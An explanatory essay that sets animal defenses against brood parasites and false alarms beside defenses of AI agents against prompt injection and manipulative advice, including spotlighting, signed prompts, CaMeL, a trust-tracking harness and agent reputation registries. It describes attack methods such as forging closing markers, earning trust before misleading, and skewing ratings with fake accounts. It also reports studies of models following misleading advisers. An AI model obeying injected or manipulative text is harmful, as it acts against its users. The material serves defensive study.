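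In 2012 Diane Colombelli-Négrel and her colleagues reported that superb fairy-wren mothers teach their unhatched chicks a kind of password. Yong (2012), in *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, describes how the team recorded sound continuously at 15 nests. From about the ninth day of incubation, each mother gave a two-second trill about every four minutes while she sat on the eggs. After hatching, her chicks begged with a call that contained one note from her trill, and this note differed from nest to nest. When the researchers swapped eggs between nests, the chicks used their foster mother's note, which shows they had learned it. They probably learned it in the egg, because the mothers stop giving this call once the eggs hatch.

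Later work supports this. In *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) played recorded notes to 27 unhatched fairy-wrens. An embryo's heart rate drops when it attends to a sound, and the embryos' heart rates fell more in response to the password note than to another note from the same trill. A cuckoo's egg tends to hatch before the fairy-wrens' eggs, and Kleindorfer told Yong that the cuckoo embryo seems to have too little time to learn the note.

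The parents do not need to know what a cuckoo sounds like. Colombelli-Négrel, Webster and colleagues (2016) note in *Vocal imitation of mother's calls by begging Red-backed Fairywren nestlings* that in the 2012 experiments, parents visited the nest more often when they heard recordings of their own chicks than when they heard cuckoos or the chicks of other fairy-wrens. They responded to cuckoos and to other fairy-wrens' chicks in the same way. The password carries a risk, because frequent calling at the nest also attracts predators. Mothers call more often when there are more cuckoos in the area.

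The password often fails, as fairy-wrens desert only about 40% of nests that hold a lone bronze-cuckoo chick. It also cannot be the only reason they abandon cuckoos. Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues (2009), in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*, found that females treat a lone chick as a warning sign and sometimes abandon a lone chick of their own. Mothers that had bred before made better decisions, and females were more likely to desert a lone chick when adult cuckoos were around.

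The call may also have evolved partly to help parents choose among their own young. In the related red-backed fairywren, Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues played begging calls at nine nests, and mothers fed their young more successfully when the calls resembled the mothers' own. The researchers point out that a good copy might indicate a well-developed chick that is worth feeding.

Some cuckoo chicks can also learn which begging calls their hosts respond to. In *Socially acquired host-specific mimicry and the evolution of host races*, Langmore, Maurer and colleagues moved bronze-cuckoo eggs into the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, which these cuckoos use less often. The chicks first begged like fairy-wrens. The foster parents' responses then shaped their calls, which became more variable and soon resembled those of young thornbills. The chicks only had to find a call that all thornbills share,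 which is probably easier than finding one specific to a single family. Still, a parent that feeds a chick more as it gets closer to the right call helps it find that call.

Drongos and fairy-wrens both check for something that the deceiver cannot predict or obtain. The drongo's check would fail if cuckoos inspected nests and chose those with eggs like their own, and the fairy-wren's would fail if cuckoo embryos had a few more days to listen. Both checks also depend on the parent acting on the result. A developer can easily give an AI agent a secret that no attacker will guess, but getting a language model to act on it reliably is much harder.

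### Random markers and shuffled prompts

A developer can put a marker before and after any outside text and tell the model to read what is between them but not follow any instructions there. If the markers are always the same, an attacker can copy the closing one into a web page and write a fake request after it, which then seems to come from the user. To prevent this, the software that runs the agent can generate a new random marker for each request. A string of 16 random letters and digits has about 8 × 10²⁴ possible values, compared with six types of cisticola egg. Because the marker changes every time, an attacker cannot find it by trial and error the way the cuckoo chicks found the thornbills' call.

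Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared three ways to mark outside text. They put markers at its beginning and end, inserted a special character between its words, or converted all of it to Base64, a code that represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols. Markers at the two ends gave the weakest protection. The better methods cut the share of successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Base64 protected best, but weaker models made more mistakes when reading it.

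In these methods, the secret is the random marker or character. Software outside the model inserts it, but nothing outside the model stops the model from obeying the marked text. An attacker therefore doesn't need to forge the marker, and may succeed just by writing an instruction that the model follows anyway. Attackers who revise their text against a particular marking method succeed far more often. A drongo can remove an egg that lacks its signature, but a language model still has to read the marked text because the user has asked about it.

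*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack with Polymorphic Prompt* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the whole prompt. For each request, the software randomly chooses both the separators around the outside text and the wording that tells the model how to treat them, so an attacker who has worked out one layout will usually face a different one. The secret is the layout in use, and again only the model enforces the rule. In the team's tests, few existing attacks succeeded, and assembling the prompt took almost no extra time.

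A short calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose there are n equally likely layouts, and an attacker who guesses the right one always succeeds. Let q be the chance that the model obeys an injection written for the wrong layout. The attacker's overall chance of success is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) · q.

If q is 5%, the attacker succeeds 21% of the time against six layouts, 6% against a hundred, and 5% against a million. More layouts make guessing less effective, but they cannot bring the success rate below q. Even a low rate matters if attackers can keep trying. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

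Randomization is still worthwhile, particularly for a product with many users. If every copy of an agent uses the same fixed markers, a single kind of fake could fool most of them, just as it would fool most of the drongos in Lund's imaginary population with identical eggs.

### Signed instructions

A developer can give genuine instructions a sign that an attacker cannot copy, instead of marking the text that the model should not obey. In *Signed-Prompt* (2024), Suo replaces sensitive commands in an authorized user's request, such as "delete", with a secret string. The model learns, through its instructions or extra training, to delete something only when it sees that string. The ordinary word "delete" in a malicious email should then have no effect. The method resisted the injections in Suo's tests, but only the model checks for the string. If the developer keeps using the same string and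 it appears once in a reply or a log file, anyone who sees it can use it to give the model commands.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to what fairy-wrens do. The software gives the model a fresh secret tag along with the user's request. The model answers every instruction it finds, including any injected ones, but should put the tag only on its answer to the user. A program outside the model discards all answers without the tag. In tests with Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, this method protected better than the others compared. However, the model spends time on answers that nobody will read, and the defense fails if the model tags the wrong answer.

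A digital signature reduces how much the model has to judge for itself. The sender uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a code from the message, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If someone alters a single word, the check fails. The private key never leaves the sender, so an attacker who reads many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. Ordinary software can check the code and refuse any sensitive action without a signed request.

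In the customer support test by Basta and colleagues, a signature would have prevented users from forging the line that confirmed a valid code, if software had checked the signature before changing the email address. The signed text would also have to name the account and the time, or someone could copy a genuine confirmation and reuse it.

Forging a signature without the key is so difficult that measuring how often attackers succeed at it would reveal little. Both the protection and the loss of usefulness depend on which actions require a signature. For example, an agent that accepts only signed instructions cannot follow an honest but unsigned installation guide.

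A signature also proves less about a message than an egg's pattern does about an egg. Once a drongo recognizes its own egg, it has nothing more to check, because the egg contains a drongo. But a message from a verified sender may contain someone else's words. For example, a code-hosting site can send a genuine, validly signed notification that quotes a stranger's malicious comment. The sender may also be the deceiver. The hidden lists of skills that Zhang and colleagues found in resumes presumably came from the applicants, so a signature proving who sent each resume would not have exposed the lists. A receiver needs other evidence, such as past conduct, to decide which verified senders to believe.

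### Letting only the user's request choose the actions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL divides an agent's work between two language models and a conventional program, so that a model that reads untrusted text never chooses which actions to take. This design does not require a model to recognize injected instructions.

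Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the details are in the meeting notes. A planning model, which sees the request but never the notes, writes a short program to open the notes, find Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. A reading model extracts the address and the name from the notes, but it has no tools and cannot change the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the steps. If someone has added an instruction to the notes to delete the user's files, it has no effect because the program has no step that deletes files.

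Fixing the steps in advance does not protect the details that the agent fills in later. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address, and the agent would follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks this record against security policies. A policy might let the agent send a document to people who already have access to it but require the user's approval for anyone else.

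This design works even if an attacker knows everything about it, including the plan, the policies and the exact wording of every prompt. The attacker can't write in the user's request, which is the only text the planning model reads, and no wording can change how the interpreter enforces the policies. This goes further than the birds' defenses, because a cuckoo's egg or chick is already in the nest when a drongo or fairy-wren has to judge it.

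The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in settings such as office work, banking and travel. It completed 77% of them with a guarantee that the agent would obey its policies, while an agent with no defense completed 84%. CaMeL also had to process nearly three times as much text. Seven percentage points is a fairly small loss for a guarantee, but the tasks people give to agents may differ from those in the benchmark.

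CaMeL works least well when the agent must read something before it can know what to do. If a user asks the agent to install a program by following the steps on the maker's site, the planning model cannot include those steps in its plan because it is not allowed to see them. A developer could let the site's text into the plan, but whoever controls the site could then choose the agent's actions. The guarantee also depends on people writing sensible policies and reading approval requests before agreeing to them.

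Even with good policies, CaMeL does not check whether information is true. If a user asks for the best hotel in a town and someone has filled a review site with false praise for one hotel, the reading model may choose it. The agent would then recommend that hotel despite having taken only actions the user asked for.

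## False alarm calls: remembering who has been unreliable

An animal that can tell its neighbors apart can also remember how reliable each has been. This is useful with alarm calls, which many mammals and birds give when they see a predator. An animal that hears one usually stops feeding to hide or look around, and it loses feeding time for nothing if there is no predator. Blumstein (2017), in *The Evolution of Alarm Communication in Rodents*, argues that as long as responding has some downside, selection favors animals that judge how reliable callers are. An unreliable caller need not be deceptive, since a young animal that panics at harmless birds wastes its listeners' time as much as a deceiver does.

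### Which calls and callers animals stop trusting

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. They run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, and look up or run into bushes at an eagle alarm. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, describe experiments from 1988 in which they repeatedly played a monkey the leopard alarm of another member of her group when no leopard was near. She soon stopped responding. But when they played the same caller's eagle alarm, she reacted as strongly as if someone had seen an eagle.

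Distrust spread between calls with similar meanings. Female vervets give a long trill, the "wrr", when they see a neighboring group approaching, and a harsher "chutter" when the encounter turns aggressive. A monkey that had stopped responding to one female's wrr also responded weakly to that female's chutter. The two calls sound different, so the listener had not just grown used to a sound. In the 1988 experiments, the listener still responded to a chutter from a different female. Her distrust was therefore limited to one caller and one subject, which makes sense if a monkey that is wrong about neighboring groups can still be reliable about eagles.

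Richardson's ground squirrels, burrowing rodents of the North American prairie, also keep track of which callers are reliable. *When ground squirrels cry badger* (Milius) describes a 2001 study in which James Hare and Brent Atkins played one squirrel's alarm calls while wheeling a stuffed badger toward the colony, and another squirrel's calls with no badger. By the tenth false alarm, listeners no longer became watchful at the second squirrel's calls. They still reacted strongly to the first squirrel's, even when no badger appeared. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because the listeners had heard both callers many times.

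Australian magpies responded much as the squirrels did. In playbacks described in *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm*, magpies heard a series of eight alarm calls. With no snake present, they spent 59% of their time watching for danger after the first call and 9% after the last. With a snake present, the figure fell from 72% to 56%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

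Ten false alarms can be enough to justify ignoring a caller if an animal has other ways to detect danger. Suppose a squirrel starts with no idea how often a caller is right, so that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After ten false alarms in a row, the chance that the next one is real is (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or one in twelve. Under the acceptance rule, the squirrel should then ignore the call only if missing a real alarm does less than 11 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Being eaten is surely more than 11 times as bad as interrupting a meal, but a squirrel that ignores one caller will seldom be eaten as a result, because it can still hear the others and see a badger for itself. An animal with only one source of warnings should be much slower to give up on it.

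Yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels of western North America, show the opposite pattern. In 2004 Daniel Blumstein and two colleagues reported that marmots stayed watchful longer after calls from unreliable callers than from reliable ones. They proposed that a marmot that cannot rely on the caller has to look for the predator itself. Reliability may not be the only reason marmots tell callers apart. Blumstein notes that they react especially strongly to calls from the young, which researchers had expected to be less reliable, and suggests that kinship may be involved.

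A record of good service also affects how animals respond to a call. Meerkats, small mongooses of southern Africa, take turns as sentinels and give quiet calls that signal it is safe to feed. According to *Experience of the signaller explains the use of social versus personal information*, foragers spent 2.1% of their time on the lookout after hearing calls from the most frequent sentinels and 5.1% after calls from those who rarely stood guard. The study measured how often each sentinel had served, which is only a rough guide to its reliability.

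### Drongos that change their voice

African cuckoos deceive fork-tailed drongos by laying eggs in their nests, but drongos also deceive other animals. In the Kalahari Desert, they follow animals that dig up food, such as meerkats and ground-feeding birds called pied babblers. Drongos often warn these animals of real predators. But when one of the animals finds a large insect, a drongo may give an alarm call with no predator in sight, then swoop down and take the insect when the animal drops it.

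In 2014 Tom Flower and his colleagues reported that they had followed 64 drongos for nearly 850 hours and seen them make 688 attempts to steal food. Stolen food can make up about 23% of what a drongo eats. The birds used 51 kinds of alarm call in their false alarms, 45 of them copied from other species. When a drongo tried again to steal from the same target, it changed its call about half the time, and was more likely to if the previous call had failed.

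The researchers then used playbacks to test whether changing calls helps. Babblers that heard three alarms responded less to the third if all three were the same kind, but not if the third was a different kind.

Remembering unreliable callers does not protect babblers from the drongo, because a copied call does not reveal who gave it. If a babbler stops trusting glossy starling alarms, it may miss a warning from a real starling, and the drongo can copy another bird instead. Ignoring every alarm that might come from a drongo would also be dangerous, since many of them are true. Judging calls by their meaning, as vervets do, would help a little more, but it also depends on knowing who is calling. A babbler that did this would treat an alarm in a new voice as another alarm about the same predator.

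An AI agent has the same problem as the babblers if it remembers only the wording of past attacks. An attacker can reword a false claim far more easily than a drongo can learn a new call. To resist reworded claims, the agent has to distrust their source.

### An adviser who helps or misleads

AI agents increasingly get advice from other agents and strangers, for example on message boards. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what six language models do with such advice. The models had to find a safe download among real websites, choose the best of four online listings while avoiding a scam, or choose which of four proposed code changes would fix a security flaw. Their adviser was another model, GPT-5, which knew the right answer and was instructed either to help the agent or to steer it toward a worse choice, giving reasons each time. The agents knew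 the advice came from outside but weren't told whether the adviser was honest.

| Task | No adviser | Misleading adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download (4 problems) | 79% solved | 29% | 83% |
| Choosing a listing (10 problems) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Choosing a code change (10 problems) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Misleading advice lowered the average by 40.6 percentage points, and the models chose the best listing slightly less often than if they had picked one of the four at random. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The results for individual models are rough because there were so few problems. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8's 75-point drop on the download task is based on only four problems.

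The researchers also asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely defeats the purpose of the task) to +1 (the best possible step). The average rating was −0.473 for misleading advice and +0.537 for honest advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but didn't because they trusted the adviser too readily. The difference in ratings supports this, though averages can hide many wrong ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 gave misleading suggestions an average of only −0.165, so its own ratings often gave little warning. Asking for a rating may also make a model examine a suggestion it would otherwise have followed without much thought.

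### A running estimate of the adviser's worth

The team then built a "vigilance harness", software that runs around the model and sends it three separate requests. The first asks the model to restate the advice as a plain action, such as "choose listing C". The second asks for a rating, v, of that action without showing the model the adviser's arguments. The third asks what the model would do with no advice. Persuasive wording therefore cannot affect the rating or the model's own choice.

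The harness keeps an estimate, λ, of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1. To update it, the harness first converts the rating into the likelihood that the adviser is well-meaning:

ℓ = (1 + v)/2

It then applies Bayes' rule, with λ as the earlier estimate:

P = ℓλ / [ℓλ + (1 − ℓ)(1 − λ)]

Finally, it moves λ part of the way toward P. The setting α controls the size of the step, and a rating near zero moves λ very little:

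new λ = λ + α · |v| · (P − λ)

Suppose λ is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the model rates a suggestion at −0.5. Then ℓ and P are both 0.25. The new λ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375, so one rather bad suggestion lowers the adviser's standing only slightly.

When the adviser and the model disagree, the harness compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. It follows the adviser if λ is higher and the model if τ is higher. τ is therefore a skepticism threshold that rises with the model's ability, because a capable agent gains less from advice.

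The harness raised the average success rate with a misleading adviser by 36.4 points, to 66.9%, close to the 71.2% that the models achieved alone. But it lowered the rate with an honest adviser from 91.1% to 73.9%, so the agents lost most of the benefit of good advice. The harness also made the models produce more text, which makes them slower and more expensive to run.

Whether the harness is worthwhile depends on p, the share of advisers who are dishonest. If every failure is equally bad, the harness does better than no defense when 36.4p > 17.2(1 − p), or when p is above about 32%. But an agent that ignores all advice solves 71.2% of the problems, and the harness beats that only when p is below about 39%. At these settings, it is therefore the best of the three policies only when p is between about 32% and 39%. The case for it is stronger where a bad choice does lasting damage, such as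 installing a virus, and where the agent also needs advice for problems it can't solve alone.

Much of the loss came from the choice of τ. Starting from λ = 0.5 with α = 0.5, a single favorable rating v raises λ to 0.5 + v²/4. If τ is 0.7, the harness follows a new adviser's first suggestion only when the rating is above about 0.89. With τ at 0.5, the results for listings and code changes improved greatly. Success with an honest adviser averaged 97%, compared with 95% without the harness, and success with a misleading one rose from 31% to 57%. In the download task, however, the same setting cut success with an honest adviser from 83% to 33%. The harness depends on the models' ratings, and in that task they rated even the right links at only about 0.05 on average, probably because all the websites looked dangerous.

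These figures also suggest that memory contributed little in two of the three tasks. A single rating cannot push λ below 0.25. With τ at 0.2, the agents solved none of the listing or code problems under misleading advice, which is consistent with the harness resetting λ to 0.5 for each problem. A ground squirrel that forgot every caller after each alarm would similarly be unable to learn which callers were unreliable. The benefit in these tasks probably came from judging each suggestion afresh, away from the adviser's arguments.

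A simpler measure was to tell the agent that advice could be helpful or manipulative and that it should follow only what it believed to be right. This raised success with a misleading adviser by 18.1 points and lowered it with an honest one by 15.6. The warning gave half the protection of the harness, with nearly the same loss when the adviser was honest. Similarly, in the study by Basta and colleagues, an instruction to be careful made some models resist both good and bad objections.

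A long memory also lets an adviser earn trust and then abuse it. Suppose λ has reached 0.95 after a series of good suggestions, and τ is 0.7. If the next suggestion is rated −0.5, λ falls only to about 0.93, and the agent follows it. A rating of −1 would lower λ to 0.475, and the agent would refuse. A patient attacker could therefore get a harmful suggestion followed if it looked only somewhat bad. The ground squirrels had the same weakness, since they kept responding to the reliable caller after the badger had stopped coming.

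### Sharing reputations

A vervet hears the same few callers for years, but an AI agent may deal with a stranger only once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the options of an agent deciding whether to delegate part of a task. It can do the work itself or use a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows, an outside agent it has come to trust, or an agent it has never dealt with. To judge a stranger, it needs information from others.

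People learn who has been unreliable through gossip. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, points out that gossip spreads a reputation faster and further than direct observation can, which gives speakers more reason to be truthful. Animals that ignore unreliable callers also give callers a reason to be truthful, because a caller loses its influence when others ignore it. Anonymous online sources have less reason to be truthful because they have less reputation to lose.

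*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) presents Cairn, a service where agents can check ratings of tools, data sources and other agents, and add their own. An unrated agent starts with a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero. One rating of 0, the worst possible, lowers the score only to 0.458, so a single malicious rater can do little harm. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so the score can follow real changes.

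The team simulated agents that always gave wrong answers and measured how well Cairn identified them, using a score that is 1 when Cairn catches every one without accusing any honest agent. The score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favored partners with better ratings. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone below a cutoff. Once an agent had a poor rating, the others stopped dealing with it, so Cairn got no further evidence of whether it was unreliable or just unlucky. The cutoff may still have protected users, but it would also have shut out honest agents after a bad start.

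Cairn also caught 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then turned bad. It was much weaker against false ratings. When dishonest raters were a minority, honest ratings outweighed theirs, but as dishonest raters approached half of the total, Cairn began to flag nearly all the honest agents as bad. A shared reputation system therefore depends on keeping dishonest raters in the minority, which is hard if one person can pose as many raters.

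### When a new name costs almost nothing

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and other users can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the three blockchains with the most activity, from the launch in January 2026 to mid-May. They found more than 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings. Most registrations were little more than placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service.

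The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone who wants to move the average to t can submit a single rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a 100-point scale would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a few more could easily raise their scores. Among ratings that used a 100-point scale, the median agent would need one more perfect score to reach an average of 90. The median cost of submitting a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base, the cheapest blockchain, to $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of a rating.

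The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account. To look for groups of accounts under common control, Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each reviewer's first funds and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no valid rating after removing flagged reviewers |
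|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people may have bought their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, which looks like automation. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid or used the agent. The designers of ERC-8004 warn against using the raw average and expect other services to filter the ratings. On two of the three blockchains, such a filter would leave most rated agents with no reputation at all.

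The scores are also plain averages of ratings that measure different things. Some ratings record quality out of 5 or 100, and others record revenue in dollars. A vervet that judged callers this way would trust a monkey's eagle alarms because its calls about neighboring groups had been accurate.

Xiong and colleagues propose using the median rating instead of the average, accepting ratings only from reviewers who can prove a real transaction, and counting all accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer. They also suggest requiring a deposit that dishonest reviewers would lose. A single extreme rating has little effect on a median, and an attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control it. But someone who can add ratings for less than a cent each can easily add that many. Proof of payment would help more, although an owner could still pay his own agent from another account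 and get most of the money back.

When new names are easy to create, a bad agent can also escape its record. An adviser whose λ has fallen to 0.2 can return under a new name and start at 0.5. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because anyone can easily make a new key. A ground squirrel can't change its identity this way because it has one voice, which its neighbors hear every day.

A sender can't escape a bad record by returning as a newcomer if receivers trust newcomers no more than senders with bad records. The harness comes close to this when τ is 0.7, because it ignores a newcomer's first suggestion unless the rating is nearly perfect. Honest newcomers then have to prove themselves before anyone listens, which they can't do if agents never try them. Agents could give newcomers small tasks whose results are easy to check, but attackers could also complete these to build a good record.

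Reputation works better for senders whose names are hard to replace, such as an established company or a website with a long history. Even then, a website's good record is weak evidence that a stranger's comment on the site is reliable.

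## Paper wasps and costly signals: making deception expensive for the sender

A bad reputation hurts a deceiver only after the deception, and only if the deceiver still needs its old identity. Some signals burden the sender immediately, and burden a faker more than a genuine sender. In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that such burdens explain extravagant displays like the peacock's train. A male has to grow the train, carry it and escape predators despite it, and Zahavi argued that only a male in excellent condition could do this. He called such a signal a handicap.

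Many biologists doubted this handicap principle until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which males choose how large a signal to grow and females respond to its size. Honest signaling was stable in the model because making the signal a little larger harmed a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Economists already had a similar theory. In 1973 Michael Spence argued that a degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find the degree easier to complete.

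### When a cost separates honest senders from fakers

Let b be the value to a sender of being believed. A genuine sender pays g to produce the signal and a faker pays f. The signal separates the two when

g < b < f.

Suppose b is 10, g is 4 and f is 15. A genuine sender gains 6 by signaling and a faker would lose 5, so only genuine senders signal and receivers can believe them. If faking becomes easier and f falls to 7, fakers gain 3 by signaling, and receivers can no longer use the signal to tell them from genuine senders. If signaling instead becomes harder for everyone, and the original g and f each rise by 8, to 12 and 23, nobody signals. Making signaling harder for everyone therefore helps only if b still lies between g and f.

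Senders may also differ in how much they gain from being believed. If every sender loses 4 units by signaling, that loss deters fakers who gain only 1 unit from being believed, but not genuine senders who gain 10. If the fakers gain 50, the same loss deters none of them.

*Why not lie?* describes an experiment in which pairs of blue jays played a signaling game. When the two birds' interests matched, signalers were honest regardless of the signal's cost. When their interests conflicted, signalers often deceived their partners if the cost was low, but did so much less if it was high. The experiment supports the idea that costs can discourage deception, but it does not show that honest signalers must bear those costs.

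Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that honest signals don't have to be costly to the sender. Suppose a chick that receives z worms gains 8z − z², so it would like four worms, but its parent does best by giving it two. If begging reduces the chick's gain by 4 for every worm it asks for, its net gain is 4z − z². This is highest at two worms, where the chick loses 8 by begging and ends up with 4. Now suppose it can ask for two worms without losing anything, and loses 4 only for each worm beyond that. Asking for three would leave it with 15 − 4 = 11, while asking for two leaves it with 12, so it still asks for two and loses nothing by begging.

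A parent can learn from a chick's begging only if the point where the extra burden begins depends on the chick's condition. For a well-fed chick, it might begin at the second worm. Biologists call this a condition-dependent trade-off.

Számadó and colleagues prove the general result. Let B(z) be the sender's benefit from receiving an amount z, and let ẑ be the amount that the receiver does best to give. When benefits and costs simply add up, signaling is honest if the trade-off that the sender faces has the form

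T = D − B′(ẑ)·(z − ẑ) − [½B″(ẑ) + ε]·(z − ẑ)² + …

where ε is any positive number. The term with B′ cancels what the sender would gain by asking for slightly more than ẑ. The squared term makes any small departure from ẑ a loss. D is what an honest sender pays (if negative) or gains (if positive) by signaling, and it appears in neither of the other terms, so it can have any value, including zero. The algebra is messier when costs and benefits multiply, but honest signals can still be free or even beneficial.

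Grafen concluded that every signal of quality must be a handicap. According to Számadó and colleagues, this followed from two extra assumptions in his model: that larger signals always cost more, and that the lowest-quality senders incur no cost because they send no signal. They also cite evidence that the peacock's train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. They prove that low-cost honest signals are possible, but not how often they evolve, and they acknowledge that a population may settle into partly dishonest signaling instead.

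What keeps a signal honest, on this view, is the potential cost of cheating, as Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, also conclude. One way to create that cost is to punish fakes. Suppose everyone pays k to signal, and a sender that receivers judge to be false suffers a penalty L. If receivers catch a faker with probability t and wrongly punish a genuine sender with probability w, the separation condition becomes

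k + wL < b < k + tL.

Suppose a signal takes nothing to produce, being believed is worth 10 units to the sender, and being punished for faking takes away 30. If fakers are punished 50% of the time and genuine senders are punished by mistake 2% of the time, a faker loses 15 units on average and a genuine sender loses 0.6. Signaling is then worthwhile for genuine senders but not for fakers, so the signal separates them almost as well as the peacock's train was supposed to, with very little waste.

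### Wasps with false faces

The European paper wasp, *Polistes dominula*, which has spread to North America, seems to have a signal of this kind. In spring, several queens may start a nest together. They fight for rank, and the winner lays most of the eggs. Some queens have plain yellow faces, and others have black spots. Biologists call a face with more and wavier spots more "broken". In the northern United States, queens with more broken faces tend to be better fighters.

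The face has only about 1% of the black pigment on a wasp's body, so a strong wasp's face can't take many resources to make. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale suggested in 2004 that other wasps keep the signal honest. Tibbetts used model-airplane paint to make some wasps' facial patterns more broken and others less broken, and painted a control group without changing their patterns. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that unpainted wasps fought unusually long with wasps whose patterns had changed, but not with the controls.

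That experiment did not show how a wasp could tell that a face was false. Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether rivals compare the face with the wasp's behavior. They painted some queens to look like the top quarter of the population and gave some a chemical that acts like juvenile hormone, which makes queens more dominant. Each queen then spent two hours with an untreated stranger of nearly the same weight. They divided the 81 trials about equally among four treatments.

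| Face | Behavior | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Few attacks, and a stable ranking |
| Stronger | Unchanged | More attacks, and more reversals of rank |
| Unchanged | More dominant | No extra attacks, but the two often failed to settle their rank |
| Stronger | More dominant | Few attacks, and a stable ranking |

Wasps whose faces signaled strength received extra attacks only when they did not behave like strong wasps. Queens given both an artificial face and the hormone treatment received no extra attacks, although their faces were just as artificial as those of the queens that did. Their faces probably did not exaggerate their strength by much, because hormone-treated queens in an earlier experiment dominated their rivals in 70% of trials.

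The results also suggest why a wasp would punish a bluffer. The wasp can probably beat a rival that looks strong but acts weak, so it gains rank by continuing to fight. Wasps can therefore keep the signal honest by pursuing their own interests, without making a sacrifice. But in brief encounters over something of little value, they judge rivals by their faces alone, so a bluff can still work.

Science Focus' *Paper wasps punish rivals with poker faces* describes a later study by Tibbetts and her colleagues in which bluffers received more attacks and their juvenile hormone levels fell. If the hormone drops while a queen is founding a nest, the harm could outlast the fight and reduce her chances of success for the whole season.

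Other animals also attack false signalers. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* describes experiments with cichlid fish, which can darken or lighten a stripe on their face. Fish with an artificially darkened stripe received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls. Fish with an artificially pale stripe received 1.5 times as much, so understating one's strength also drew more aggression.

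### Doubts about the wasps

Researchers in Europe have mostly found no evidence that the wasps' facial patterns signal anything. For *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus* (2013), Green, Leadbeater and colleagues followed wild wasps in southern Spain through a breeding season. They used genetic tests to count the offspring of 252 queens in 38 shared nests, and also counted the offspring of 56 queens that nested alone. They estimated the rank of 97 queens and recorded whether 118 survived for a month. Queens with more broken facial patterns did not have more offspring, higher rank or better survival.

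Earlier experiments in Spain had found no sign that wasps avoid rivals whose faces have more broken black patterns, and a laboratory study of Italian colonies had found no link between facial pattern and rank. Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues then ran a stricter test, using odorless wasp lures that differed only in their faces (*Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population*, 2018). Queens responded the same way to the different faces, both when the lures guarded food and when they approached the queen's nest.

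These wasps may have little to signal with. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011), in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps*, compared six populations and found the least broken facial patterns in Italy. Many queens in Italy and Spain have no black spots, so a rival can't tell from their faces which of them is stronger. The differences between populations seem to come partly from body size, climate and a parasite that is absent from the American populations.

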